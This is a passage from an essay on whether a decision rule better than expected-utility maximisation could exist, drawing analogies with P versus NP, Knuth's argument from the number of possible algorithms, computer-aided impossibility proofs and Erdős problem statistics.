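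A person who maximises separately at each choice is open to the same criticism. Gauthier's straightforward maximisers lose the benefits of cooperation because they treat keeping an agreement as a fresh choice. But maximisation does not require the restriction that misled statisticians before Stein, since a maximiser can compare complete policies. In the statistical case, a maximiser who believes that the quantities come from a common distribution will already use all the measurements together.

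Dropping the axioms one at a time tests only the assumptions that people have written down. The usual table of options, states and outcomes may contain other, unstated restrictions, which this method would miss.

Even an explicit assumption may deserve more suspicion than it gets, as von Neumann's premise about sums did. The independence axiom is persuasive when the choice is between an apple and a banana, but that does not show that it holds when a person cares about certainty. Buchak's rule is a concrete example of a decision rule without independence, just as Bohm's theory is of a theory with hidden variables. But Bohm's theory only had to match the predictions of quantum mechanics to refute the claim that no such theory was possible. Buchak's rule also has to be rational, and people disagree about whether it is.

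The last sign is that people mistake a standard method for the best one. Maximisation is certainly standard, since students learn it first and often learn other rules as departures from it. It has worked well in practice, but so did the sample mean and school multiplication, so its familiarity and success are weak evidence that nothing better exists.

In arithmetic, people could not defend the standard method on its reputation for long, because anyone could count the steps. Statisticians could check Stein's proof just as easily, but many kept using the old method, partly because they doubted that total squared error was what mattered. People who compare decision rules agree even less about what to measure. If someone has already published a better rule, this disagreement could explain why most decision theorists still prefer maximisation.

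Where people agree on a measure, simpler rules have sometimes beaten the usual ways of maximising, as the portfolio tests showed. Equal division works there for much the same reason that the James–Stein rule works for baseball players. Both give little or no weight to differences in past results that are mostly due to chance.

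## P versus NP: a non-existence belief that still rests on failure

Arrow and Turing proved that what people were looking for did not exist, while Karatsuba found the method that Kolmogorov thought impossible. In the case of P versus NP, most computer scientists believe that a certain kind of fast method does not exist, but nobody has proved this or found such a method.

### Finding a solution and checking one

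It can take an hour to solve a Sudoku puzzle and only seconds to check a finished one. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve fast, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check fast. The question is whether the two classes are the same, so that there is a fast way to find a solution whenever there is a fast way to check one.

A method counts as fast if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. If n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps takes a million, which a computer can do in an instant. But there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and no computer could try them all.

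Suppose you can invite up to 100 people to a party, subject to conditions such as "Ann comes, or Ben stays away, or Cal comes". Each condition mentions at most three people. You can easily check a given guest list against the conditions. Finding a list that meets them all is an example of a problem called 3SAT, which nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. 3SAT is also *NP-complete*, which means we can quickly translate any problem in NP into it. Researchers have identified tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, and a fast method for any one of them would prove that P equals NP.

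Problems sometimes turn out to be easier than anyone had proved. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Mathematicians had known since the mid-1970s that this problem was in NP, but they did not prove it was in P until 2002.

The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled researchers on P versus NP three times. Hemaspaandra and Gasarch, in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, give these results:

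| Poll | Replies | P ≠ NP | P = NP | P ≠ NP, share of all replies | P ≠ NP, share of those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 61% | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 83% | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 88% | 88% |

The rise from 61 to 88 per cent came mostly from a fall in the number of undecided respondents, not from growing confidence. In 2002, 22 people said they didn't know, and in 2012 only one did. The 2019 poll offered only "yes" and "no". Among people who chose a side, the share that chose P ≠ NP hardly changed. In 2019 it was 99 per cent among those who Gasarch knew had thought seriously about the problem. Donald Knuth, one of the best-known computer scientists, disagrees with the majority because of the vast number of possible algorithms.

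The problem was still open at the end of November 2026, after 55 years, according to Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026).

### The symmetry objection

For about half a century, people have failed both to find a fast method and to prove that none exists. If the first failure is evidence against a fast method, the second seems to be evidence for one, so perhaps they cancel out. The computer scientist Ryan Williams made a similar complaint in his reply to the second poll, which appears in Hemaspaandra and Gasarch's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74*. He said that conjectures should rest on knowledge, and that treating our own ignorance as a reason to believe that P ≠ NP is far too human-centred.

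Scott Aaronson replied in a 2006 blog post, *Reasons to believe*, that the failure to find a fast method would be hard to explain if P = NP. He thought the lack of a proof that P ≠ NP was easy to explain even if the claim is true, because such proofs are much harder to find than methods are.

Suppose that researchers would by now have had a 70 per cent chance of finding a fast method if one existed, but only a 5 per cent chance of proving that none existed if that were true. The probability that they would have neither a method nor a proof is then 30 per cent if P = NP and 95 per cent if P ≠ NP, so the two failures together are about three times as probable if no fast method exists. If proofs were as easy to find as methods, both probabilities would be 30 per cent, and the failures would not favour either answer.

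This reply needs evidence that the proof is hard other than the fact that nobody has found it, and researchers have identified specific obstacles. One is that very similar problems can be easy. If each condition about the party mentions at most two people instead of three, there is a fast method, even though there are just as many possible guest lists. So the number of possibilities alone can't prove that 3SAT has no fast method, since the same argument would wrongly show that the easier problem has none either.

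Another obstacle, called relativisation, rules out simple versions of Turing's method. His proof about the halting problem still works if every program can consult an *oracle*, an imaginary device that instantly answers questions of one chosen kind. But P equals NP with some oracles and not with others, so an argument that works with every oracle cannot settle the question.

If proving P ≠ NP is much harder than finding a method that shows P = NP, then news that someone has settled the question, without the answer, should make P = NP more believable. In 2019 Gasarch asked people who believed that P ≠ NP to imagine getting such news from three respected researchers. Only 17 of the 89 who answered said they would switch to P = NP, though Gasarch said he would. Lance Fortnow, one of those who would not, explained that the three researchers Gasarch had named were the kind who would have proved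 P ≠ NP. He might have answered differently if they had been experts on algorithms.

The weaker part of Aaronson's reply is the assumption that researchers would probably have found a fast method if one existed. Moshe Vardi, another respondent in 2012, thought that people had barely begun to explore the possible algorithms. Lipton (2014), writing with Ken Regan in *Could We Have Felt Evidence For SDP ≠ P?*, adds that most people who looked for a method wanted a practical one. A method that takes n²⁰ steps is fast by the official definition, but for 100 guests it would take 10⁴⁰ steps, about ten billion times the number of possible guest lists. Few people would have had a reason to look for such a method.

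Lipton and Regan also quote the physicist Aram Harrow on whether the attempts were independent. Before anyone understood NP-completeness, thousands of researchers in unrelated fields were in effect looking for a fast method for 3SAT without knowing it. But Harrow points out that their successful methods for other problems relied on only a few ideas, such as making small improvements until no more are possible, or splitting a problem into parts. Perhaps there are few good ideas to find, or perhaps researchers have all learned similar mathematics and miss the same ideas.

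### Near misses

In 2014 Aaronson withdrew his earlier post in favour of a stronger argument. In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, he says that the probability of P ≠ NP should be more like 99 per cent than 50, because the claim has passed severe tests and there would be no good reason for it to pass them if it were false.

One of his examples is the Set Cover problem. Suppose a health service wants to build as few clinics as possible while making sure that each of 1,000 villages has one nearby. Finding the smallest number is as hard as an NP-complete problem. But always building the clinic that would serve the most villages still without one is a simple, fast method that does fairly well.

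Suppose ten well-chosen clinics would be enough. At every stage, those ten would together serve all the remaining villages, so at least one would serve a tenth or more of them. The clinic we build next serves at least as many, so at most nine tenths of the remaining villages are left. If we start with 1,000 villages, fewer than one is left after 66 clinics, so every village is served. In general, the method never needs more than about ln(n) times the smallest possible number of clinics, where n is the number of villages and ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 villages, ln(n) is about 6.9.

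Other researchers, using very different mathematics, proved that any fast method whose guarantee is better than ln(n) by a fixed percentage, however small, would also give us a fast method for an NP-complete problem, so P would equal NP. A guarantee of 0.99 × ln(n) would be enough. If their proof had also worked for a guarantee slightly worse than ln(n), which the simple method meets, they would have proved that P = NP.

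Two separate lines of work approached the same number from opposite sides, and a small further step in either would have proved that P = NP. Nobody took either step, which is to be expected if P ≠ NP, because both are then impossible. If P = NP, someone could have taken one, perhaps by accident. Aaronson says that such near misses keep happening, as if an "invisible electric fence" kept the two kinds of problem apart. He could not think of any near miss in which a slightly different number would have given a proof that P ≠ NP.

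This is better evidence than an ordinary failed search, because researchers working on something else could have proved that P = NP without trying to. But it may be evidence of a boundary other than the one between P and NP. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who firmly believes that P ≠ NP, suggested in a comment on Lipton and Regan's post that a doubter might explain the near misses by a real boundary between problems that familiar kinds of fast method can solve and problems that need an unfamiliar kind.

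### When near misses mislead

Something like this may already have happened. Some of Aaronson's other examples concern how many steps 3SAT takes. He and two colleagues had a method for a certain kind of game that takes roughly N to the power log N steps for a game of size N. They also had a way to translate a 3SAT problem with n variables into a game of size roughly 2^√n. Combining the two gives

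(2^√n)^√n = 2ⁿ

steps, which is no better than trying every possibility. If either the method or the translation had been a little more efficient, they could have solved 3SAT in far fewer steps. Aaronson argued that many coincidences like this one strongly suggest that 3SAT needs exponential time, which means about cⁿ steps for some number c greater than 1.

This claim, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is stronger than P ≠ NP, because a method that takes 2^√n steps would refute it but still be too slow to count as fast. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports OpenAI's October 2026 announcement that it had disproved the hypothesis with a method that solves 3SAT in less than exponential time. Two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis are helping to lead an independent review of the proof.

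Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) adds that Anthropic published a separate refutation hours later. OpenAI's proof has passed a check by Lean, a program that verifies each step. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist in Vienna, expects the proof to survive, though people still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked matches the one in the paper.

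If the proof is correct, the near misses about the running time of 3SAT need a different explanation from Aaronson's, and may have reflected the limits of familiar methods, as Gowers's doubter would say. The near miss in Set Cover does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the new method is not fast enough to show that P = NP. But similar reasoning would have led people to a false conclusion about a closely related question, so near misses deserve less weight than they seemed to deserve in 2014.

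A month later, another belief in non-existence fared better. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is no efficient way to calculate the permanent of a matrix. For a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. Changing the plus sign to a minus gives the determinant, which is easy to calculate even for large matrices. OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of the conjecture on 23 November 2026, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Anthropic said that no human mathematician had checked its proof, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

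Neither proof settles P versus NP, but Aaronson said he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. His reply to the symmetry objection depends on such proofs being hard to find. If they become easier to find and researchers still cannot prove that P ≠ NP, their failure will start to count as evidence for P = NP.

### The linear programming test

Lipton and Regan had also tried to test the near-miss argument by asking whether it would have misled people in the past. Their test case was linear programming, which includes problems such as how many loaves and cakes a bakery should make for the highest profit, given limited flour and oven time. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan published the first provably fast method for such problems. His method also gives close approximations for many *semidefinite programs*, a wider class of problems.

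Suppose you want to divide people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. If semidefinite programs are easy, a fast method can always separate at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best division. But a fast method that guaranteed more than 94.1 per cent would prove P = NP. Before 1979, someone might have found it strange that the small difference between these percentages should matter in such a simple problem, and concluded that semidefinite programs were hard.

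The comparison is not very close. The two results about Set Cover meet, whereas 87.8 and 94.1 per cent leave a gap. A reader also pointed out that the example, if it suggests anything, suggests that semidefinite programs are easier than NP-complete problems, which most people still believe. Regan saw a different weakness, that proving these results would have revealed why the percentages differ, and said the example was the best he could do.

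Khachiyan's result did not surprise experts as much as a fast method for 3SAT would, because programmers already had a method that solved most practical linear programs quickly. By contrast, Aaronson noted in 2006 that the best programs for 3SAT and similar problems work surprisingly well on some cases but fail badly on others.

The field's real mistakes are more worrying. In his introduction to the 2012 poll, Lane Hemaspaandra listed three beliefs that most theorists had once held and that proved false. One was about programs with very little memory. Such a program can confirm that a route through a large network exists if someone shows it the route one step at a time. Most theorists thought that nobody could convince it in a similar way that there was no route, but Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi proved that this is possible. Another was about what a questioner with limited computing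 power can learn from a powerful but untrustworthy partner. Adi Shamir proved that the questioner can learn far more than most theorists had thought, including who would win certain complicated board games.

In all three cases, theorists had underestimated what some kind of method could do, and if P = NP, they are making the same mistake now. But the list leaves out the guesses that turned out to be right. Aaronson argued that when decades of research fail to find something, it usually doesn't exist, and that the exceptions are just more famous. Gil Kalai, who helped refute a well-known conjecture in geometry, said in 2014 that P = NP would be a far bigger surprise than any in the history of mathematics. Gowers objected that this is circular, because how surprised we ought to be depends on how good the evidence was.

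### Whether the search for a decision rule has similar support

A defender of maximisation could try to use both of Aaronson's arguments. The reply to the symmetry objection partly applies here. If "better" means fitting our considered judgements more closely, nobody has stated the claim that no better rule exists precisely enough to prove it. We should therefore expect to have no proof of the claim whether or not it is true, so the lack of one is hardly evidence that a better rule exists.

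But the same vagueness makes a better rule harder to recognise. Anyone could check the solutions produced by a fast method for 3SAT, whereas readers of a new decision rule might never agree that it was better. Suppose again that a better rule, if one existed, would have an 80 per cent chance of still lacking general acceptance. The current lack of a generally accepted better rule is then only 1.25 times as probable if none exists as it is if one does, compared with about three times in the example for P versus NP.

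Decision theory also has something like near misses, where a repair fixes one fault but introduces another. Epstein and Schneider's change to maxmin expected utility stops the dealer from profiting, but the changed rule no longer fits the common choices in Ellsberg's problem. Buchak's Rhoda can avoid losing money to the dealer by predicting her later choices, but she then turns down free information.

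These failures are not independent, however, because both rules give up the independence axiom, which protects a maximiser from the dealer. There is also no number, like ln(n), that measures how close each attempt came to succeeding. Critics who think turning down free information is a minor drawback might say Buchak has already succeeded.

The arguments about P versus NP apply directly to agents with limited computing power. A health service that wants the fewest clinics is maximising, and if P ≠ NP, no fast procedure can always find the best plan, or even guarantee one that beats the ln(n) factor by a fixed percentage. The simple method is therefore about as good as possible in the worst case. Another procedure might still do much better on the maps that health services actually use, which can be tested by trying it.

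## Whether the number of possible rules makes a better one likely

Donald Knuth, unlike most computer scientists, believes that P = NP, partly because there are so many possible algorithms. If the number of possible algorithms is a good reason to believe in a fast one that nobody has found, the number of possible decision rules may be a good reason to believe that one of them is better than maximisation, however many searches have failed.

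### Knuth's argument

Knuth gave the argument in an interview, InformIT's *Twenty Questions for Donald Knuth* (2014). The official definition of a fast method limits its steps to a fixed power of the problem's size, but that power can be enormous. Knuth takes an example from his article *Mathematics and Computer Science* (1976). It starts with a tower of ten 10s, each the exponent of the one below it. The value of that tower is the height of a second tower of 10s, whose value is the height of a third, and so on. Reaching Knuth's number takes more repetitions than anyone could count. An immense number of algorithms would run within such a limit, and he finds it hard to believe that all of them fail.

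Knuth admits that some of this reasoning is naive. In a later interview, the AI Podcast's *Donald Knuth*, he says he often sees unexpected things happen when there are enough possibilities. For example, some odd sequence of multiplications and other operations might happen to reveal whether a network contains a route that visits every point once, an NP-complete problem.

A similar argument about decision rules would run as follows:

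1. There are a vast number of possible decision rules.
2. Maximisation is the best rule only if none of the others is better.
3. It is very unlikely that so many rules would all fail to be better.
4. So a better rule probably exists.

The number of possible rules is vast. Even with only 93 choices, each between two options, a rule can select either option in each choice, so there are 2⁹³ possible rules, or about 10²⁸. Nearly all of them are absurd, but the argument requires only one good rule.

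The second premise follows from what "best" means, and it helps explain why the argument is tempting. Ken Regan (2020) noticed that more people claim to have proved P = NP than P ≠ NP. He suggested that it may be easier to imagine finding one thing that works than ruling out infinitely many. But being easier to imagine does not make success more likely, so the argument depends on the third premise.

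Sometimes a count is enough to prove that something exists. Knuth points out that two people in the country must have the same number of hairs on their heads, because nobody has more than a few hundred thousand hairs and there are many more people than that. But there is no similar limit on how many decision rules can be worse than maximisation, so counting the rules cannot prove that a better one exists.

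### Why a count settles nothing alone

Suppose there are N possible rules, and each has a probability p of being better than maximisation, independently of the others. The probability that at least one is better is then

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If N is 10²⁸, the results for different values of p are:

| Chance that a given rule is better | Expected number of better rules | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
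| 10⁻³⁰ | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10⁻²⁹ | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10⁻²⁸ | 1 | 63% |
| 10⁻²⁷ | 10 | 99.995% |
| 10⁻²⁶ | 100 | almost 100% |

Two people can agree on the number of rules and still disagree completely about whether a better one exists, because one puts the probability p that a random rule is better at 10⁻³⁰ and the other at 10⁻²⁶. Nobody has an intuition for the difference between probabilities this small. Testing rules would not help much, because if you examined a thousand at random and none was better, you could conclude only that p is probably below 0.3 per cent.

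Even if there are infinitely many possible rules, rather than 10²⁸, a better one may be unlikely. If every rule had the same chance of being better, however small, at least one would almost certainly be better, but the chances may shrink as the rules get longer. Suppose we write rules as strings of 0s and 1s, so that there are 2ᴸ rules of length L, and each has a 1 in 4ᴸ chance of being better. The expected number of better rules of length L is then 1/2ᴸ. Over all lengths from 10 upwards, this adds up to 1/512, so the probability that any of these infinitely many rules is better is less than 0.2 per cent.

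### Rules that fail together

The formula also assumes that each rule succeeds or fails independently of the others. That assumption is often badly wrong, because a single fact can rule out every candidate.

A very large set of possible rules can contain none that meets a few conditions. In the smallest case of Arrow's theorem, two voters rank three options without ties. Each voter has 6 possible rankings, so there are 36 combinations. A voting rule assigns one of the 6 possible group rankings to each combination, so there are 6³⁶ rules, or about 10²⁸. Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, used a computer to find every rule that satisfies both weak Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives. There are exactly two, and each makes one of the voters a dictator, so none of the 10²⁸ rules meets all of Arrow's conditions.

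The computer took less than a second because it could discard many rules at once. It chose a group ranking for one combination after another, and went back as soon as its choices broke a condition. If the first two choices conflict, for example, it can discard all 6³⁴ rules that begin with them. Tang and Lin also proved that if a satisfactory rule existed for any larger number of voters or options, one would exist for this smallest case too.

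Independence does most of the work, because it requires a rule to settle each pair of options separately. Two voters can rank a pair in four ways, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to settle each pair and 16³ = 4,096 ways to settle all three. Most of these sometimes produce a cycle. Tang and Lin found that only 94 always produce a ranking:

- 2 copy one voter's ranking.
- 2 turn one voter's ranking upside down.
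- 6 ignore the voters and always return the same ranking.
- 84 let the voters affect only the order of two neighbouring options.

Treating the conditions as independent can be misleading. Two rules meet both conditions, because each copies one voter and so can never go against a preference that both voters share. Weak Pareto alone allows 6¹⁸ rules, or about one in 10¹⁴. If the same proportion of the 94 satisfied it, the expected number would be about 10⁻¹², and we would wrongly conclude that no rule meets both conditions. Both survivors are dictatorships, which we also wouldn't expect, since only 2 of the 10²⁸ rules are dictatorships.

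Facts that exclude whole classes of candidates are not rare. Kerber, Lange and Rowat report in *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) that Geist and Endriss used the same approach to find 84 impossibility theorems about extending a ranking of single objects to a ranking of sets. This problem is close to decision theory because a set can represent an option's possible outcomes when their probabilities are unknown.

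Even with infinitely many candidates, all of them can fail. There are infinitely many computer programs, but Turing proved by a diagonal argument that none of them can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. Similarly, under the no-free-lunch theorems, no search method outperforms any other on average if every possible problem counts equally.

Maximisation also shows that a large number of alternatives need not include a better one. If an environment has 100 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. None of them has a higher expected reward than the optimal one. Someone who did not know the theorem about optimal policies might be sure that one of so many would do better.

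Suppose one rule is better than another if it fits our considered judgements more closely. Nobody knows of a fact that excludes every rival to maximisation in this sense, but there may be one. If you think there is a 40 per cent chance of such a fact, your probability that a better rule exists can be at most 60 per cent, even if there are infinitely many possible rules.

### Euler's squares

In other cases a large space did contain something that people believed impossible. Knuth describes one that began with the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler. In a Latin square, each symbol appears once in every row and once in every column. Two Latin squares are partners if, when we place one on top of the other, every pair of symbols appears exactly once. Here is an example of size 3, with numbers in one square and letters in the other:

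| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1a | 2b | 3c |
| Row 2 | 2c | 3a | 1b |
| Row 3 | 3b | 1c | 2a |

Euler showed how to construct partners of every size except 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on, and believed none existed for those sizes. He was right about 2 and 6. There are more than 800 million Latin squares of size 6, and in 1900 a French mathematician showed by exhaustive analysis that none of them has a partner. About twenty years later an American published a proof for the remaining sizes, but it had a serious flaw.

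In 1952 a group at the University of California at Los Angeles programmed a computer to look for a partner for one square of size 10. The program filled in the cells one at a time and had found nothing after many hours. Completing the search for that square's partner would have taken several hundred years, and Knuth estimated that there were at least 10²⁶ squares of that size.

The mathematician Parker then found a better method. He listed every way to place a letter ten times, once in each row and column and each time on a different number. He then looked for ten such placements that filled the square without overlapping. In 1959 his program took less than a minute to find that the square from Los Angeles has exactly one partner. Knuth estimates that this method was about 100 billion times faster than the earlier one. Partners exist for every size above 6, so Euler was wrong about all the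 remaining sizes.

Before the answers were known, sizes 6 and 10 would have looked much the same to someone who relied on counting. Both had a great many candidates and no known success, but size 6 had no solution and size 10 did. The failed search in 1952 was also very weak evidence that no solution existed, even though the searchers were highly competent and the square they examined had a partner.

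### What a large space does to a failed search

A large number of possible rules may raise the starting probability that a better rule exists, and it may also lower the chance that an attempt would find one. Someone who starts out 90 per cent sure that a better rule exists, and gives each attempt a 1 per cent chance of finding one if it does, should still be 88 per cent sure after 20 failures. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance, the probability would fall to 52 per cent.

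If the rules were independent and we knew p, we would learn nothing about the others by examining some of them. A million failures among 10²⁸ rules would leave the probability that a better one exists almost unchanged. But people start with rules that are short, seem natural and have some reason behind them, so we learn much more from their failures about short rules than about long ones.

Almost all the rules in a large space have long descriptions and are little more than arbitrary lists of answers. Of the 2⁹³ rules for 93 choices, fewer than one in 500 has a description at least ten binary digits shorter than a complete list of its 93 answers.

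Imagine someone who initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a short better rule exists, a 60 per cent chance that all the better rules are too long for people to find, and a 10 per cent chance that there are none. Twenty attempts then fail, each of which had a 10 per cent chance of finding a short one if it existed. The probabilities change as follows:

| | Before | After 20 failures |
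|---|---|---|
| A short better rule exists | 30% | 5% |
| Only long better rules exist | 60% | 81% |
| No better rule exists | 10% | 14% |

This person should still be 86 per cent sure that a better rule exists, but should no longer expect anyone to find it by similar means. Knuth's argument and the argument from failure can therefore both be partly right, since the number of rules may support the existence of a better rule while the failures count against one that people could state and use.

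### Starting probabilities from precedents

We could ask how often people have been wrong about similar things instead of counting rules. But choosing the precedents is difficult, because mistakes are much easier to remember than the cases where people were right.

The Jacobian conjecture is a recent example. It says, roughly, that if a set of polynomial formulas passes a certain test for being reversible near every point, then other polynomial formulas reverse it everywhere. According to Fortune (2026), the problem dated from 1939. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's model Fable had found a counterexample. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* reports that his post included the formula. Others had verified it by the next morning.

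Aaronson has a rule that long-sought objects usually don't exist. In discussing its exceptions, he pointed out that few people hear about it when somebody confirms what everyone already believed. When a reader objected that conjectures had turned out both ways, he replied that mathematicians have often had little else to go on, and that experience had taught them they would be right more often than wrong. He may be right, but he was giving an impression rather than a count of cases.

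Other lists are biased in the opposite direction. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) includes a table of mathematical conjectures and the people who proved them. One entry is the Weil conjectures, made in 1949, which Pierre Deligne finished proving in 1973. Someone who took their precedents from this table might conclude that conjectures are always true.

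Reports of successful searches have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents what the company calls a selection of results on long-standing problems. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. Without that number, we can't use the results to estimate how often such searches succeed.

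A better sample would include problems whether or not anyone had solved them. The nearest thing to this is the database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, which Thomas Bloom and Terence Tao maintain. Willems (2026), in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, gives these figures for 17 October 2026:

| Status | Problems |
|---|---|
| Proved | 336 |
| Disproved | 139 |
| Solved in some other way | 101 |
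| Unresolved | 645 |

Bloom's *Erdős Problem #143* explains that "proved" means the answer is yes. Of the 475 problems with a yes-or-no answer, the answer was yes for 71 per cent and no for 29 per cent. If beliefs that something does not exist failed at the 29 per cent rate, that would suggest a starting probability of about 29 per cent that a better decision rule exists.

That figure is doubtful for several reasons. The unresolved problems may differ from the others, and if we treat them all as yes-or-no questions, the final share of negative answers could be anywhere from 12 to 70 per cent. A positive answer does not always confirm that something doesn't exist, because some of the problems ask whether it does. Erdős could also ask a question without expecting a particular answer.

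It would also be easy to count the same evidence twice. Many of these problems took years to settle, so the 29 per cent may already reflect a period of failure. Someone who starts at 29 per cent and then allows for five failed attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of finding a better rule if one exists, would lower the probability to 19 per cent. That reduction is justified only if the 29 per cent describes new conjectures and not ones that had already survived a long search.

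New conjectures avoid this problem, but many of them stay unresolved. *MECA* (2026) describes a program that produced 100 conjectures and gave each to a second program, which had five hours to prove or refute it. 54 were still unresolved. So even if every attempt is recorded, the settled conjectures may not be representative of all of them.

The length of a search is not a reliable guide either. Hisano and Sornette studied how long it takes to prove conjectures in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012). They concluded that there were too few data and that the growing number of mathematicians hid the underlying pattern. They could not reject a simple model in which a conjecture has about a 1 per cent chance of being settled by a proof each year. On that model, about half of all conjectures would still be unsettled after 70 years, roughly as long as people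 have been looking for alternatives to maximisation.

Results can also come much faster when new people or methods join the search. Epoch AI (2026) chose 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, and 17 of them had solutions by 29 October. Willems reports that the share of resolved problems in the database has risen from 35.5 to 47.2 per cent since the first snapshot. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes one of the newcomers, Wouter van Doorn, who is among the most active commenters on Bloom's website, works for a customer-support company and never finished his master's degree in mathematics.

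The precedents therefore suggest that long-standing beliefs turn out to be wrong often enough to take seriously the possibility of a better decision rule, but they give no reason to start out 90 per cent confident that one exists.

### Proving that something exists without finding it

Knuth's main point in the interview was that a proof of P = NP would probably have no practical use. He expects the proof to be non-constructive, meaning it would show that a fast method exists without giving the method.

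One of his examples is Hex, a game played on a board of hexagonal cells. Two players take turns placing a stone on an empty cell. One tries to connect the left and right edges, and the other the top and bottom. When the board is full, exactly one player has connected their edges, so there are no draws. Since the game must end, one of the players has a strategy that wins whatever the other does.

John Nash proved that the player with a winning strategy must be the first. Suppose instead that the second player had one. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if the extra stone were not there. An extra stone never does any harm, and if the strategy called for the cell it occupied, the first player could put another stone anywhere else. Both players could then force a win, which is impossible. The proof doesn't show what the first player's winning strategy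 is, and Knuth doubts that anyone will ever know it for a board of 100 by 100 cells.

Hex also shows that counting strategies is not enough to tell whether a winning one exists. Both players have an enormous number of strategies, but at least one of the first player's guarantees a win and none of the second player's does. Nash's proof relies on the facts that Hex cannot end in a draw and that an extra stone never hurts the player who has it, and it works for a board of any size.

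The decisive example for Knuth was a theorem about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. You can simplify a graph by deleting points or lines, or by shrinking a line until its two ends become one point. In some families of graphs, simplifying a member always produces another member. For example, if you can draw a graph on paper without any lines crossing, you can still do so after simplifying it. If you can't draw a graph this way, you can simplify it to one of two graphs, called obstructions. One has five points, all joined to one another, and the other has two sets of three points, with every point in one set joined to every point in the other.

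Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that every family closed under these operations has a finite list of such obstructions. According to Kang and colleagues, the proof took twenty papers and more than 500 pages, published between 1983 and 2004. There is a fast way to check whether a graph contains any given obstruction, so every such family has a fast test that checks for each obstruction on its list. But for many families nobody knows the full list, and researchers who have found 20 obstructions might be unable to tell whether there are more.

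This is good evidence that fast methods can exist without anyone knowing them. It is weaker evidence that P = NP, because the theorem proves these methods exist by showing that the lists are finite, and nobody has found a similar reason for 3SAT to have a fast method.

We can even have a method without knowing that it is fast. A commenter on Aaronson's 2006 post pointed out that we already know an algorithm that would quickly find solutions to 3SAT if P = NP. One such algorithm runs all possible programs together, giving half the time to the first, a quarter to the second and so on, and checks every answer they produce. If one of the programs is fast, the combination is too, by the official definition. But if the fast program is number 1,000 on the list, it gets only one step in every 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the combination would be useless in practice.

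This trick works because a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. We can't use it to find a decision rule that is better by the standard of our considered judgements, because nobody has a quick test for one.

By a narrower version of that standard, a better rule might exist almost trivially, as a table that lists every possible choice and the option people would favour in each after careful thought. If they would still choose the common pattern in the Allais lotteries, the table fits their judgements about cases better than maximisation does. But nobody could write it down. A table that covered every combination of 416 yes-or-no facts would need more than 10¹²⁵ entries, and Knuth calculated that fewer than 10¹²⁵ cubes smaller than a proton would fill the known universe.

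Such a table is probably not what anyone means by a better rule. It depends on people reaching a settled judgement about every choice, and it contains no reasons for its answers. People also have judgements about general principles, and a table that contained the Allais pattern would break the independence axiom, as Buchak's rule does.

If we count rules that nobody could find or run, a better rule than maximisation could exist without changing how people should choose in practice. An insurer or a doctor who learned of a non-constructive proof that such a rule exists would still have no alternative to use. The proof might, however, persuade researchers to look for a simpler rule with some of the same advantages.

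## What has been proved about decision rules themselves

Arrow's theorem concerns rules for groups. Similar theorems concern a single agent's choices, and most of them show that no decision rule in some class meets every requirement on a short list. A theorem showing that no rule improves on maximisation would make it unnecessary to argue from failed searches.

### Choosing without probabilities

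Suppose a trader has to stock a market stall for one day in an unfamiliar town. The weather may be hot, mild or wet, and the trader has no idea how probable each is. The first three columns give the utility of each possible stock in each kind of weather:

| | Hot | Mild | Wet | Worst | Midway between best and worst | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** | 3 | 3 | 7 |
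| Umbrellas | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | **5** | 3.3 | 7 |
| Ice cream | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | **4** | 10 |
| Tea | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3.3 | **5** |

Four well-known rules select four different stocks:

- **Maximin** looks only at the worst outcomes, so it selects bread.
- **Hurwicz's rule** gives the best outcome a weight of α and the worst a weight of 1 − α. With α at one half, it selects umbrellas.
- **Equal weighting** treats every kind of weather as equally probable and maximises expected utility, so it selects ice cream.
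- **Minimax regret** measures how far each stock falls short of the best one for the weather. The best stocks are worth 7, 5 and 10, and tea never falls short by more than 5.

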